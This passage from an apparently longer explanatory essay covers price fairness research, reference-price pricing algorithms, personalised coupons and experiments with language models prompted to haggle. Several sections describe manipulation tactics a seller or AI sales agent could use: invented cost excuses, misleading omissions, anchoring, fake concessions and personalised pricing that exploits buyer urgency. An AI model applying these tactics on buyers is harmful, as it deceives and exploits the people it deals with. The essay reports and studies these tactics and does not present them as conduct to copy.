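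A high former price can also make today's offer look like a rare bargain, an explanation Armstrong and Chen gave in the 2013 version of their paper. A buyer who believes the camera normally costs $650 has little reason to look elsewhere, since other shops probably charge about that much. If the $650 price is false, the buyer pays $450 and misses the same camera for $420 in the next shop.

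## Which prices do buyers call unfair, and how can a seller use that?

People sometimes refuse a purchase that would leave them better off because they think the price is unfair. The camera buyer, whose limit is $500, would gain $50 by paying $450, but might still walk out on hearing that the shop charged $400 until its only rival sold out this morning. A seller who wants to charge the extra $50 needs a better explanation for the price, and buyers accept some explanations much more readily than others.

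### What buyers and sellers feel entitled to

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986), in *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, looked for the rules people use to judge fairness. In 1984 and 1985 they telephoned people in Toronto and Vancouver and asked them to judge how shops, landlords and employers behaved in short stories. In one story, a hardware store that has been selling snow shovels for $15 raises the price to $20 the morning after a large snowstorm. Of the 107 people who heard it, 82% called the increase unfair.

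But people accept some increases. In another story, a transport mix-up causes a local shortage of lettuce. A grocer pays 30 cents more per head and raises the price by the same amount, which 79% found acceptable. In a third, Red Delicious apples run short, and a grocer who gets a shipment at the regular wholesale cost raises the retail price by 25%. 63% called this unfair, even though other apples were plentiful in the story. Both grocers charge more during a shortage, but only the apple grocer makes a bigger profit.

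Kahneman and his co-authors explained the pattern with a principle they called dual entitlement. Customers feel entitled to the terms of a reference transaction, meaning a relevant precedent such as the price they paid last time or the going market price. They also accept that the firm is entitled to its usual profit on that transaction. The firm may raise its price to protect that profit, but not to increase it at the customers' expense.

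Suppose a shop normally buys the camera for $300 and sells it for $400, a profit of $100. If the wholesale price rises to $340, the principle allows the shop to charge $440. If the wholesale price stays the same and more people want the camera, the principle allows only $400, although some would pay $500.

The principle is less strict when costs fall. In one story, a factory saved $20 on each table and kept its price the same, and 53% of respondents found this acceptable. A shop could therefore pass on a $40 cost increase, keep the higher price when the cost came back down, and end up earning $40 more per camera. Going by these answers, most people would not object to either step.

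The reference transaction is whatever people regard as normal, even if they don't think it just. Kahneman and his co-authors expected that terms people resent at first could become the standard for judging later ones. *What Makes a Price Fair?* (Herz and Taubinsky, 2018) likewise treats people's experience of a market as a reference point for fairness.

These percentages all measure opinions about imaginary firms, from samples of about 100 to 150 people in two Canadian cities. Respondents gave up nothing by calling a price unfair, and some who condemned the hardware store would presumably still have bought the shovel.

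### Paying to punish

Economists use the ultimatum game to test whether people will give up money rather than accept an unfair split. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum such as $10. The other, the responder, can accept or reject the offer, and if they reject it, neither player gets anything. *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game* (Sanfey, Rilling and colleagues, 2003) reports that proposers most often offer about half. Responders reject offers of around 20% about half of the time, although a responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount.

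People who reject $2 may be venting anger, or they may be deliberately trying to make the proposer lose money. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* compares the ordinary game with a version in which a responder who rejects an offer loses their own share but the proposer keeps theirs. People rejected 33.3% of unfair offers in the ordinary game and only 6.5% in this version. Anger may still matter, since it could be stronger when people can act on it, but most of those who rejected offers seem to have given up their share so that the proposer would lose money too.

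This willingness to punish can make fairness profitable even for a selfish proposer. Offering $5 leaves the proposer with a near-certain $5. Offering $2 leaves $8 if the responder accepts, so the proposer averages $4 if responders accept half of the time. The low offer earns more on average only if responders reject it less than 37.5% of the time, because 62.5% of $8 is $5.

Punishing an unfair offer also costs more as the sums grow. A paper by the economist Solomon Polachek and his co-authors describes an experiment in India in which people rejected fewer low offers as the stakes rose. The threat of rejection may therefore protect someone buying a car less than someone buying a snow shovel.

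People also judge a price by why they think the seller set it. In *Why did you do that?*, Campbell (1999) proposed that consumers sometimes infer a firm's motive from its price, and that this affects whether they think the price is fair. One of the Canadian telephone surveys fits her proposal well. In it, 74% of respondents said it was unfair for a store to auction its last Cabbage Patch doll, a toy in short supply, a week before Christmas. When the store said the money would go to UNICEF, the United Nations children's charity, 21% called the auction unfair, even though the winning bidder would pay the same. Kahneman and his co-authors had a simpler explanation, that the store no longer profits at customers' expense. The survey results are consistent with both explanations.

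A person selling a camera for $450 can say, "I'm only selling it to pay for my daughter's course," which makes it sound as if they need the money. An AI sales agent can write the same sentence whether or not it is true.

### Making the same price look fair

Kahneman and his co-authors pointed out that firms have an incentive to present their terms as fair. This practice is fairness framing, and the researchers' findings suggest how a seller might do it.

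The simplest way is to blame costs. If the agent says that its supplier has just raised the wholesale price by $40, a $440 camera resembles the lettuce case instead of the apple case. The seller probably does have less room to lower the price if the claim is true, but hardly any buyer can find out if it is false.

An agent can mislead buyers with a true claim by leaving something out. In one of the telephone survey's stories, a grocer raised the price of peanut butter already on the shelves because new stock would cost more, and 79% of respondents called it unfair. If an agent mentions a supplier's price increase but not that the camera it is selling was already in the stockroom, buyers may accept a higher price because they assume the seller paid more for that camera.

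Citing costs to justify a price may be less persuasive in practice than the lettuce answers suggest. *Consumer perceptions of price (un)fairness* (2002) reports that reminding people of a seller's costs, explaining price differences and showing them past prices made prices seem only modestly fairer.

A seller can also change what buyers count as the normal price. In two versions of a story about a popular car in short supply, a dealer raised the price by $200. When the dealer had been charging the list price and now charged $200 more, 71% of the people who heard the story called the increase unfair. When the dealer had been charging $200 below the list price and now charged the full amount, only 42% did. The second group could see the increase as the end of a discount, while the first could only see it as a surcharge.

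This gives a shop a good reason to set a list price of $450, sell the camera for $400 on ordinary days, and call the $50 a discount. When demand picks up, the shop can end the discount instead of adding a surcharge, and none of this requires it to say anything false. Kahneman and his co-authors similarly predicted that firms will often cut prices through discounts rather than lower the list price, because customers resist the end of a discount less than an increase in the list price.

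A seller who haggles can also try to get a concession by making one first. The classic evidence comes from a study of volunteering, not shopping. In *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*, Cialdini, Vincent and colleagues (1975) asked students to accompany a group of young offenders on a two-hour trip to the zoo, and about 17% agreed. They first asked other students to work as unpaid counsellors for two hours a week for at least two years. After these students refused, 50% agreed to the zoo trip.

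Psychologists call this the door-in-the-face technique. It could work just because the trip sounds small after the larger request, much as $480 sounds modest after $620. But in a second experiment the technique failed when a different person made the smaller request, which suggests that students agreed because they felt they should return a concession. Genschow and colleagues repeated the original procedure in 2021 and got similar rates of agreement.

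The camera seller might open at $620, hear $300 from the buyer, and come down to $480. The $140 cut looks like a favour even if the seller never expected to get $620. In that case, a buyer who raises their offer in return is paying for a concession that wasn't real. The students in the zoo experiments weren't spending money and didn't suspect the other side of wanting theirs, so buyers may well feel less obliged than they did.

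### Halfway between which numbers?

"Let's meet in the middle", the rule that settled the price of the folding bike in Project Deal, appeals to fairness more directly. If the buyer offers $300, an opening price of $480 gives a midpoint of $390, and an opening price of $620 gives $460. With the buyer's offer fixed, the seller gets half of every dollar it adds to its opening price.

If the owner will accept no less than $300 and the buyer will pay no more than $500, a price of $400 splits the surplus equally. The seller gets $90, or 45% of the surplus, at a price of $390, and $160, or 80%, at $460.

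A buyer could cancel the effect by starting lower. The buyer would have to offer $160 to keep the midpoint at $390 when the seller opens at $620. Most people would find that embarrassing, and research on anchoring suggests they tend to make higher counteroffers when the opening price is higher. If the buyer answers $620 with $340 instead of $300, the midpoint is $480, and the seller has gained about 64 cents for each dollar added to the opening price.

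A seller who plans to propose splitting the difference can't open too high. Against an offer of $300, any opening price above $700 puts the midpoint above the buyer's limit, and a very high price may end the conversation before anyone suggests the midpoint. The tactic also conflicts with the staged concession. A seller who comes down from $620 to $480 before proposing to split the difference with a buyer at $300 gets $390, the same as if they had opened at $480. A well-designed agent would therefore suggest meeting halfway before it has conceded much, or use the concession to get the buyer to raise their offer first.

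### When the offer comes from a machine

Buyers who punish unfair people may not punish an unfair machine. In the 2003 experiment, Sanfey and his colleagues put 19 responders in a brain scanner. Each had just met ten people and then saw ten offers that they believed came from those people, one from each, and ten identical offers from a computer. The researchers had fixed all the offers in advance. Everyone accepted the even splits, but they rejected offers of $1 or $2 out of $10 significantly more often when they thought a person had made them.

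Unfair offers from people also produced more activity in the anterior insula than unfair offers from a computer did. This brain region is active in anger and disgust, among many other states. Responders with more activity there rejected more of the unfair offers. That fits the idea that people get less angry at an unfair computer, though 19 people is a small sample for a correlation.

The computer in that experiment had no owner, whereas a shop's AI earns money for the shop. *Bad News?* (Garvey, Kim and Duhachek, 2022) studied something closer to an actual sale. It found that when an offer was worse than expected, people were more likely to buy and more satisfied if it came from an AI than if it came from a human. Its example is an Uber passenger who pays for a ride into town and then sees a price three times as high for the trip back. When an offer was better than expected, people responded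 more favourably to a human.

Garvey and his co-authors attribute both results to the motives people read into an offer. Because few people think of a machine as greedy or kind, most neither resent it for a high price nor thank it for a low one. The researchers call this a "blind spot" for consumers and ask whether it is right to use AI to get around people's resistance to poor offers. They also advise marketing managers to let an AI deliver bad news.

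Later experiments have produced conflicting results on how far this goes. Vijayakumar, Yang and DeFranza (2026) told people they were playing the ultimatum game with either an AI or a human. The partner proposed to keep 90 cents of a real dollar and give the participant 10 (UCD Michael Smurfit Graduate Business School, *People act more rationally when interacting with AI*). People accepted such offers more often from the AI (PublicPolicy.ie, *Does Interacting with AI Make Us Think More Rationally?*). The researchers attributed the difference to a belief that AI makes decisions by reason. On a nine-point scale from feeling to reason, participants rated AI decisions at 8.35 and a typical human's at 4.33.

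*Ultimatum Bargaining*, by Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues, found that players generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike. But in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), a study of 2,658 people in Britain and the United States, participants thought it more appropriate to reject an offer from a machine than one from a human. People may not act on that judgement, but in an experiment by Borthakur and colleagues, they did reject disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than comparable ones from humans.

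*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) came closest to real haggling with a language model. In the experiment, 78 participants at the University of Osaka bargained over 100 points, each worth about 25 US cents, with either another person or OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The two sides alternated offers, up to three in all, and the points lost value with each delay. Participants accepted 85.3% of opening offers below 50 points from another person and 86.0% of those from the model.

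The size of the offers may explain some of the disagreement. GPT-5.4 opened by offering 40 points nearly every time. That is only mildly unfair, and most people accept such offers from anyone. Sanfey and his colleagues found their difference at offers of 10% and 20% of the total, and Vijayakumar and her colleagues used offers of 10%. If people are more lenient with machines mainly when offers are very lopsided, an AI seller has the most to gain from those offers. In the ultimatum game, if people rejected a machine's $2 offer 30% of the time instead of 50%, the machine would earn $5.60 on average, more than from an even split. But the experiment by Borthakur and colleagues doesn't fit this explanation.

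People's responses to a machine also depend on who gets its money. In another version of the Osaka experiment, the model's earnings could go towards a participant's pay, and acceptance of unfair offers rose to 97.6%. Similarly, *Social preferences toward humans and machines* reports that participants in an online study of 1,198 people showed more concern for a machine's payoff when they knew a person would receive it.

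The Osaka experiment doesn't show that buyers will be lenient toward a shop's AI because the shop has an owner. Participants knew only that their own pay might depend on an AI's earnings, so some may have accepted low offers out of self-interest. The people who stood to gain also had not chosen the unfair offers, whereas a shop owner decides what the AI is for, so a buyer who thinks about the owner has someone to blame.

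Buyers probably react differently to a pricing algorithm than to a chatty sales agent. Garvey and his co-authors found that people read stronger intentions into an AI with humanlike features and responded better to its generous offers. A pricing algorithm that displays only a number seems very machinelike, so buyers should resent its high prices less. They may give a chatty sales agent more credit for its concessions but also resent its high prices more. In Osaka, participants offered an average of 41.7 points to other people and 38.2 to the model, so appeals to give and take may work less well for an openly artificial agent.

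An AI seller may have another advantage, unrelated to motives. *Bargaining with algorithms* (Shen and Jin, 2024) reports five studies in which consumers adjusted their counteroffers less when they bargained with an algorithm, because they thought it was precise and had market knowledge. If buyers therefore stay closer to the asking price, the midpoint between that price and their counteroffer also rises. Their trust is misplaced if the algorithm opens with a high price regardless of the camera's condition.

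### Fairness as protection

A buyer who didn't care about fairness would be immune to most of these tactics, including the supplier's price increase, the daughter's course and the appeal to meet halfway. But a seller would also have no reason to fear such a buyer, and Kahneman and his co-authors give good grounds for thinking that sellers' fear of buyers who do care about fairness keeps prices down.

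In one telephone survey, 68% of people said they would switch to a drugstore five minutes further away if the nearer one raised its prices while a competitor was temporarily closed. Losing two thirds of its customers would be disastrous for the shop, though each would have to travel only five minutes further. In a laboratory experiment, about three quarters of students chose to split $10 equally with a stranger who had treated someone else fairly rather than split $12 equally with one who had not, giving up a dollar each to reward or punish behaviour that had never affected them.

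Some firms appear to have taken the threat seriously. During a severe petrol shortage on the American West Coast in 1920, Standard Oil of California rationed its customers and held its prices, although no law required it to. Historians who read the company's confidential papers concluded that its officers wanted to appear fair. Ski resorts don't charge all they could in peak weeks because, as an industry saying goes, "If you gouge them at Christmas, they won't be back in March."

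This protection can hurt buyers. A shop that keeps its cameras at $400 during a shortage will run out, and some people who would gladly have paid $500 will go without. The protection is also imprecise. When a grocery chain charged more in a town where it had no competition, people objected about equally whether the difference was 5%, 10% or 15%, so a seller who expects the same anger at any of these levels may as well charge 15% more.

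Most importantly, people can punish only what they notice. Of the stories described here, people most condemned the one in which a landlord learns that a tenant has taken a job nearby and is unlikely to move, and so raises the rent by $40 a month more than he had planned. 91% called it unfair. An AI seller that personalises prices can similarly charge more to a camera buyer who has mentioned a wedding on Saturday. The respondents knew what the landlord had planned to charge and why he changed his mind, but the camera buyer sees only one price and perhaps a sentence about rising costs.

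## What does a pricing algorithm learn from buyers who remember past prices?

A seller that deals with the same buyers repeatedly influences what they consider a normal price. A price cut increases sales today, but it can make next week's ordinary price look like an increase. Software that maximises revenue over many weeks can therefore earn more by managing buyers' expectations, even if its designers never mention bargains or fairness.

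### Demand with a memory

Agrawal and Tang (2024), in *Dynamic Pricing and Learning with Long-term Reference Effects*, describe such buyers with this formula:

D(*p*, *r*) = H(*p*) + η⁺(*r* − *p*)⁺ − η⁻(*p* − *r*)⁺

D is the expected number of sales when the price is *p* and the buyers' reference price is *r*. H(*p*) is base demand, the number of sales if buyers had no reference price. The small plus sign after a bracket turns a negative value into zero, so at most one of the last two terms is nonzero. Each dollar the price is below the reference price adds η⁺ sales, and each dollar above it removes η⁻ sales. Buyers are loss-averse if η⁻ is larger than η⁺, gain-seeking if it is smaller and loss-neutral if the two are equal.

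Suppose a camera shop sells memory cards, with a base demand of 100 − *p* cards a week at a price of *p* dollars, and η⁺ and η⁻ are both 0.5. If buyers think of $50 as normal, the shop sells 65 cards at $40, which is 5 more than base demand because the price looks like a bargain. At $60, it sells 35 cards, which is 5 fewer than base demand.

The model also needs a rule for updating the reference price. Under exponential smoothing, the next reference price is ζ*r* + (1 − ζ)*p*, where ζ, between 0 and 1, measures how slowly buyers forget. *No-regret Learning in Price Competitions under Consumer Reference Effects* (Golrezaei, Jaillet and Liang, 2020) cites estimates of ζ from 0.47 to 0.925, depending on the product. A price loses half of its influence in about one period at the low end and about nine at the high end.

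Agrawal and Tang propose a simple average instead. After *t* weeks, the reference price is (*r*₁ + *p*₁ + … + *p*ₜ)/(*t* + 1), where *r*₁ is buyers' initial reference price. The first week's price counts as much as the most recent week's. Such a long memory is plausible because shoppers can now look up old prices on tracking websites, and Google shows how a hotel's price compares with its average over the past year.

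### Two weeks of memory cards

Suppose the shop sells cards for two weeks. Buyers start with a reference price of $50, and in the second week their reference price is the average of $50 and the first week's price.

First-week sales are 100 − *p* + 0.5(50 − *p*), or 125 − 1.5*p*. A shop that considers only the current week charges $41.67 and earns $2,604. That price lowers the reference price to $45.83. In the second week the best price is $40.97, which earns $2,518, for a total of $5,122.

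A shop that plans ahead includes the effect of its first price, *p*₁, on the second week. The most it can earn in that week is (112.5 + 0.25*p*₁)²/6, so it chooses *p*₁ to maximise

*p*₁(125 − 1.5*p*₁) + (112.5 + 0.25*p*₁)²/6.

A shop that plans for both weeks charges $45.10 in the first week and $41.26 in the second. It earns $2,586 and then $2,553, for a total of $5,140. Compared with the short-sighted shop, it earns $18 less in the first week and $35 more in the second, when it sells slightly more cards at a slightly higher price.

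The net gain is only about 0.3%, which most shops wouldn't notice amid normal variation in sales. But short-sighted pricing does more damage if it continues. The best price for any single week is (100 + 0.5*r)/3, which is below the reference price r whenever r is above $40. Each week the shop charges less than buyers expect, which lowers their expectations, until the price and the reference price both settle at $40. The shop then earns $2,400 a week, compared with $2,500 if it had kept its price at $50.

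In *Dynamic Pricing Strategies with Reference Effects*, Popescu and Wu (2007) also found, using a much more general model, that managers who ignore how today's price changes buyers' later expectations systematically charge too little. Software that corrects this mistake will raise prices, but charging a steady $50 doesn't mislead anyone.

### When it pays to start high

A shop could try to earn more by starting with a high price and then cutting it, rather than keeping the price steady. Whether this works depends mainly on how long buyers remember past prices.

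Charging high prices to raise buyers' expectations hardly helps a seller when buyers are loss-averse and their memory of past prices follows exponential smoothing. The memory of a high price soon fades, so the seller has to keep charging high prices, and losing sales, to keep expectations up. Earlier research cited by Agrawal and Tang found that, with linear base demand, the best fixed price earns almost as much as the best sequence of prices, and that the shortfall stays below a fixed amount however long the selling period lasts. In Popescu and Wu's model, the best price also settles at a constant if buyers are loss-averse. Otherwise it cycles, because buyers respond more strongly to price cuts than to increases.

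Nasiry and Popescu (2011) studied buyers who compare a price with a mix of the lowest and the most recent price they have seen. Constant prices are best for a seller facing these buyers too, because they would remember one deep discount and every later price would look worse.

The result changes when buyers remember a simple average of past prices, because an early high price then counts as much as a recent one. In an example from one of Agrawal and Tang's proofs, rescaled here to fit the memory cards, the shop charges $63.94 for the first 30% of a long selling period and $46.30 for the rest. It earns about $2,306 a week at the higher price and about $2,697 a week at the lower one. The average is $2,580 a week, 3.2% more than the $2,500 from the best fixed price. The percentage stays about the same for longer selling periods, so the total dollar loss from keeping the price fixed grows with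 the length of the period.

The order of prices matters because a high price can make only later prices look good. Suppose a shop charges $45 one week and $60 the next. If it swaps them, buyers have a higher reference price when they see the $45. Agrawal and Tang prove that a swap like this never reduces revenue when buyers are gain-seeking or loss-neutral, so a sequence that never raises the price is optimal for these buyers. For loss-averse buyers, some sequence of falling prices still earns nearly as much as the best sequence, and the shortfall in revenue grows only with the logarithm of the number of weeks.

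They also work out the price sequence for straight-line base demand. The shop may hold the highest allowed price for a while. In the memory card example, it then cuts the price in week *t* by about *r*/(6*t* + 1), where *r* is the previous week's reference price. With a reference price near $60, the cut is about $1 in week 10 and 10 cents in week 100. The cuts shrink because each new price has less effect on a longer average.

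In the two-price version, late buyers pay $46.30 instead of $50, so the policy doesn't hurt everyone. But about 4.5 of the 58 cards the shop sells in an average week after the cut go to people who buy only because the price used to be higher. If base demand shows what a card is worth to people, those buyers pay more than it is worth to them, like the buyer in Thaler's arithmetic who valued a camera at $430 and paid $450. This is a borderline case of exploitation, because some people did pay the $63.94, but the shop chose that price partly for the impression it would leave.

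The model assumes that buyers never wait, which makes this strategy look easier than it is. Buyers who notice that the shop's prices always fall have good reason to wait. If they do, the high opening price will sell fewer cards than the formula predicts. Agrawal and Tang acknowledge this limitation.

They also point out that a seller in their model could briefly post a very high price, which hardly anyone would pay, and profit from the higher reference price for weeks. Only the cap on allowed prices limits this. They suggest that a better model might let a price influence buyers' expectations only through sales at that price. But real buyers may also be influenced by prices at which nothing sells. In the outlet stores Ngwe studied, shoppers gave nearly full weight to list prices that nobody had ever paid.

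A falling price doesn't prove that a seller is managing expectations, because sellers also cut prices to clear stock. A clothes shop with coats left in January would discount them even if its customers didn't remember past prices. The shop in the model has unlimited stock, so it never has this reason to cut prices.

### Learning how buyers respond

So far the shop has known the demand formula. A real seller has to estimate it from sales, and each price it tries also changes how buyers respond to later prices.

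Agrawal and Tang's learning algorithm avoids this problem because it doesn't need to estimate every number in the formula. Two numbers are enough to calculate a nearly optimal markdown, and the algorithm can get both from the best single-week prices at two different reference prices. For the memory cards, the best single-week price is $43.33 when buyers expect $60 and $44.33 when they expect $66. The algorithm needs only the slope of the line through those points, which is 1/6, and the point where the line would meet the price axis, which is $33.33.

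To find the first of these prices, the algorithm sets prices that bring the buyers' average to $60. It then tries a price a set distance above or below its current estimate and uses the resulting sales to adjust the estimate. Each trial moves the average, so the algorithm brings it back to $60 before the next one. This means it is already controlling buyers' expectations during its experiments, well before it starts the markdown.

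Researchers judge such algorithms by their regret, the revenue they lose compared with a seller who knew the formula from the start. Here regret grows roughly in proportion to √*T*, where *T* is the number of weeks. If the selling period is 100 times as long, total regret is about 10 times as large, and regret per week is about a tenth as large. No algorithm can make regret grow more slowly than √*T*, even when buyers have no memory.

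However, the algorithm's designers specify in advance that buyers average past prices, that base demand is linear, and what reference price buyers start with. The algorithm learns how strongly buyers react to a bargain, but the designers build in the assumption that buyers like bargains.

den Boer and Keskin (2022), in *Dynamic Pricing with Demand Learning and Reference Effects*, allow for a seller who can't observe the reference price or the rule that changes it. For loss-averse buyers, their algorithm changes the price very slowly, so that expectations have time to follow, and it also achieves the lowest possible rate of regret. They designed a statistical test for whether customers are loss-averse or gain-seeking as well. Since the best strategy can depend on the answer, a seller could test its customers first and then choose between steady prices and repeated sales.

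In *Learning to Price with Reference Effects*, Kazerouni and Van Roy (2017) build less knowledge of buyers into their algorithm. They imagine a shop that sells a new line of coats each winter and can change the price every week. Demand depends on the current price and several earlier ones, but the shop doesn't know how, or even whether a high price last week helps or hurts sales now.

The algorithm uses Thompson sampling. Before each season, it picks a possible demand formula at random, favouring those that fit past sales. It treats that formula as true, calculates the best price for every week and charges those prices. Afterwards it uses the new sales to update how likely each formula is. Early on, the formulas it picks vary a lot, so the shop tries very different price sequences. As evidence builds up, the formulas become more alike and the shop settles on the sequence that earns the most.

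The algorithm has to try whole sequences of prices because the effect of a price may show up only weeks later. Kazerouni and Van Roy compared it with two simpler sellers in simulated seasons of 20 weeks, in which demand depended on the last six prices. One ignored past prices, and the other took them into account but always chose the best price for the current week. The algorithm's shortfall from the best possible revenue fell quickly towards zero per season, while the other two sellers kept falling short however many seasons they had to learn.

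Kazerouni and Van Roy write that with reference effects, "the learning problem involves learning how to influence consumer behavior." Their simulated buyers had no particular psychology, since the researchers drew the effects of past prices at random, with positive and negative effects equally likely. The planner found and used whatever pattern was there. It would presumably do the same with a real human weakness that fitted the formula, even if its designers hadn't identified that weakness.

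A seller can't learn how buyers respond to remembered prices from old records if its prices have barely changed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) includes a simulation that uses *reference discounts*, the discounts buyers have come to expect, as reference prices. Each pricing policy led buyers to expect a different typical discount, and only a record that combined several past policies covered the whole range. A company that has often changed its pricing may therefore already have the data it needs.

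*Pricing Today, Shaping Tomorrow* (Zou, Li and Zheng, 2026), the most recent theory, makes planning ahead easier by adding to the revenue from each sale an estimate of how that sale changes later revenue. In simulations, this cut regret by 41% compared with a seller that considered only the current customer. Each sale affected later revenue through the firm's backlog of orders, which the firm could see, rather than through a reference price that buyers remembered. The method might suit buyers whose expectations change only when someone buys, but the seller would first need a way to observe those expectations.

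### When a rival sells the same thing

Competition could make it less worthwhile for a seller to manage buyers' price expectations. Golrezaei and colleagues studied two firms whose buyers form a single reference price from both firms' prices. Neither firm knows the demand formula, the reference price or what its rival charges. Each repeatedly adjusts its price slightly in the direction that would raise its current revenue.

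Prices settle if the firms shrink their adjustments over time at a suitable rate. Neither firm can then earn more in the current period by changing its price, and the prices match what buyers expect. With adjustments of constant size, prices settle faster in some cases and never settle in others. Guo, Ying and colleagues (2023), in *No-Regret Learning in Dynamic Competition with Reference Effects Under Logit Demand*, found that prices also settle when each product has its own reference price and buyers choose between the two products or neither.

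Neither pair of firms plans ahead, so these results describe short-sighted software. A single short-sighted shop selling memory cards settles at $40 by pricing below what buyers expect every week, which is good for buyers. The outcome with two shops that plan ahead is less clear. If buyers have one reference price for both shops, a shop that charges more to raise it loses sales now and shares the later benefit with its rival. If each product has its own reference price, the shop keeps more of the benefit.

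Competing algorithms might instead keep prices high by colluding. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) notes that most experiments on such collusion use one method, Q-learning, and that there is little evidence that firms commonly use it to set prices.

### Coupons for 20 million customers

All of these results are theorems and simulations that assume how buyers behave. *Personalized Promotions in Practice* (Baek, Ma and Mitrofanov, 2025) is the closest thing to a field test. It describes work with a large American home decor retailer that emails each customer a daily coupon for 10%, 12%, 15%, 17% or 20% off an order. The retailer's old system sorted customers into rough groups, mostly by how long they had been customers and how much they spent. The new system predicts how likely each customer is to buy with each coupon, then picks the coupon with the highest expected revenue,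 within a budget.

Suppose that out of every 10,000 customers of a certain type, 100 would buy with a 12% coupon and 105 would buy with a 20% coupon. On $100 orders, the smaller coupon brings in $8,800 and the larger one $8,400, so the algorithm offers these customers 12%. If 120 would buy with the larger coupon, it brings in $9,600, so the algorithm offers them 20%.

The retailer randomly split more than 20 million customers between the two systems in May and June 2024. Over the 11 days that Baek and colleagues report, revenue was 4.5% higher with the new system, on the same promotional budget. The retailer sent only about 12% more coupons for 12% off, but revenue from orders that used them tripled. The new system was evidently good at finding people who would have bought anyway and giving them a small discount.

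The system also accounted for customers' memory of past discounts. In the historical data, customers who had received a large coupon in the past week responded less to another good one, so the software tended to send them smaller discounts for a while. The test can't show how much of the 4.5% came from this, because the retailer changed everything about its targeting at once.

Baek and colleagues looked for the memory effect more directly in 150,000 customers who received random coupons for 11 days. Customers who had recently seen only small coupons were generally more likely to buy. Among those offered a small coupon on a given day, the purchase rate was 137% higher if their previous seven coupons had all been small too. This figure probably rests on very few purchases, because only one customer in 128 would get seven small coupons in a row by chance, and customers bought something on fewer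 than one day in a thousand. If the comparison used only days that followed a full week of random coupons, it involved fewer than about 5,000 customer-days and probably fewer than ten purchases.

Someone who received 20% off on Monday may have bought the lamp that day and have no use for Thursday's coupon, which is also a simpler explanation than disappointment. The random coupons show that sales were lower after earlier offers, but not whether customers were comparing discounts or had already finished shopping.

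If customers do compare each coupon with the best one they remember, a retailer can earn more by planning ahead than by choosing coupons day by day. Baek and colleagues prove that the best plan in that case repeats a cycle. For customers who remember three days, one such cycle is 15% off for three days, 12% for three days and 20% for one. Each lower discount lasts three days, the time customers take to forget the better offer before it. The 20% coupon then arrives when 12% has come to seem normal. The retailer's system did not plan ahead in this way, since it chose each coupon only for the next day's revenue.

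## What do language models do when they are told to sell?

A pricing algorithm has to learn from sales what buyers respond to, but a language model has probably learned this already from its training text, which is likely to include negotiation textbooks, sales manuals and records of people haggling. The model becomes a sales agent through its prompt, the written instructions it receives before a conversation starts.

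Experiments with prompted sellers can show whether a model can profit from a tactic when told to use it. It is harder to show whether the model would use the tactic when told only to get a good price. In most of these experiments the buyer is also a language model, so the results are better evidence of how easily models are swayed than of how easily people are.

### One extra instruction

In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models haggle over 161 items from Craigslist, an American classified-ads site. The seller's target price was higher than the buyer's. Each pair bargained over every item twice, for 322 negotiations per condition.

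In the baseline condition, the seller's prompt told it to bargain for a higher price. In the second condition, the prompt also described the anchoring effect and told the seller to open above its target, without saying how far above. In the third, the seller had the same instruction, but the buyer's prompt warned of the tactic and advised the buyer to remember its own target, consider a counteroffer close to that target, and ask what justifies the price.

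The researchers scored each agreed price *p* with two formulas:

seller's utility = (*p* − seller's minimum) / (seller's target − seller's minimum)

buyer's utility = (buyer's maximum − *p*) / (buyer's maximum − buyer's target)

A score of 1 means a side got its target, and 0 means it got the worst price it would accept. Suppose the camera's seller hopes for $480 and the buyer hopes to pay $380. Under Takenami and colleagues' rule, the buyer's maximum is 30% of the way down from $480 to $380, at $450, and the seller's minimum is 70% of the way down, at $410. At a price of $445, the seller scores 0.5 and the buyer scores 0.07.

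With OpenAI's GPT-4o on both sides, the seller's average utility rose from 0.61 to 0.98 when the prompt told it to open high. For the camera, that is a rise from $453 to $479, almost the seller's full target. Warning the buyer brought the score down only to 0.92, or $474. The other models followed the same pattern:

| Model on both sides | Baseline | Seller told to open high | Buyer also warned |
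|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4 | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.76 |

The warning cancelled about a sixth of the seller's gain for GPT-4o and about half for Qwen2.5.

The researchers never showed the agents their price limits, which existed only in the formulas, so the average utility of −0.41 for GPT-4o's buyers doesn't mean they knowingly paid far beyond a limit. The buyer's prompt also allowed it to pay more for a really good item or one with other perks, a line the researchers added to keep negotiations from breaking down. As a result, the experiment can't show how many sales a high opening would lose, which is the main risk of the tactic with people.

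The instruction may also have changed more than the opening price. Takenami and colleagues print a pair of conversations in which GPT-4o offers an apartment. In the baseline, it opened at its target of $2,550 and settled at $2,150. When told to open high, it started at $2,750 and settled at $2,450. The opening rose by $200 and the final price by $300, which is more than anchoring alone should produce. The buyer made the same counteroffers both times, $1,530 and then about $1,900, but the seller told to open high conceded less at first and then hinted that it might include utilities. A prompt about gaining "an advantage in the negotiation" could easily make a model bargain harder throughout, not just open higher.

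### Changing only the number

*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by fixing the seller's opening price for a camera in advance, at either $550 or $520. Three early versions of Google's Gemini played the buyer. On average, Gemini 1.5 Pro paid $445 after the higher opening and $432 after the lower one, Gemini 1.0 Pro paid $470 and $455, and Gemini 1.5 Flash paid $481 and $476. Each extra dollar in the opening price therefore added 18 to 49 cents to the final price. The top of that range is close to the figure for the estate agents who toured the house.

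When the buyer made the first offer, Gemini 1.5 Pro and 1.0 Pro paid $423 and $435, less than in either of the other conditions. Gemini 1.5 Flash paid more, at $486. Oh and colleagues see a possible advantage for buyers in going first, but the evidence is weak because one of the three models was an exception.

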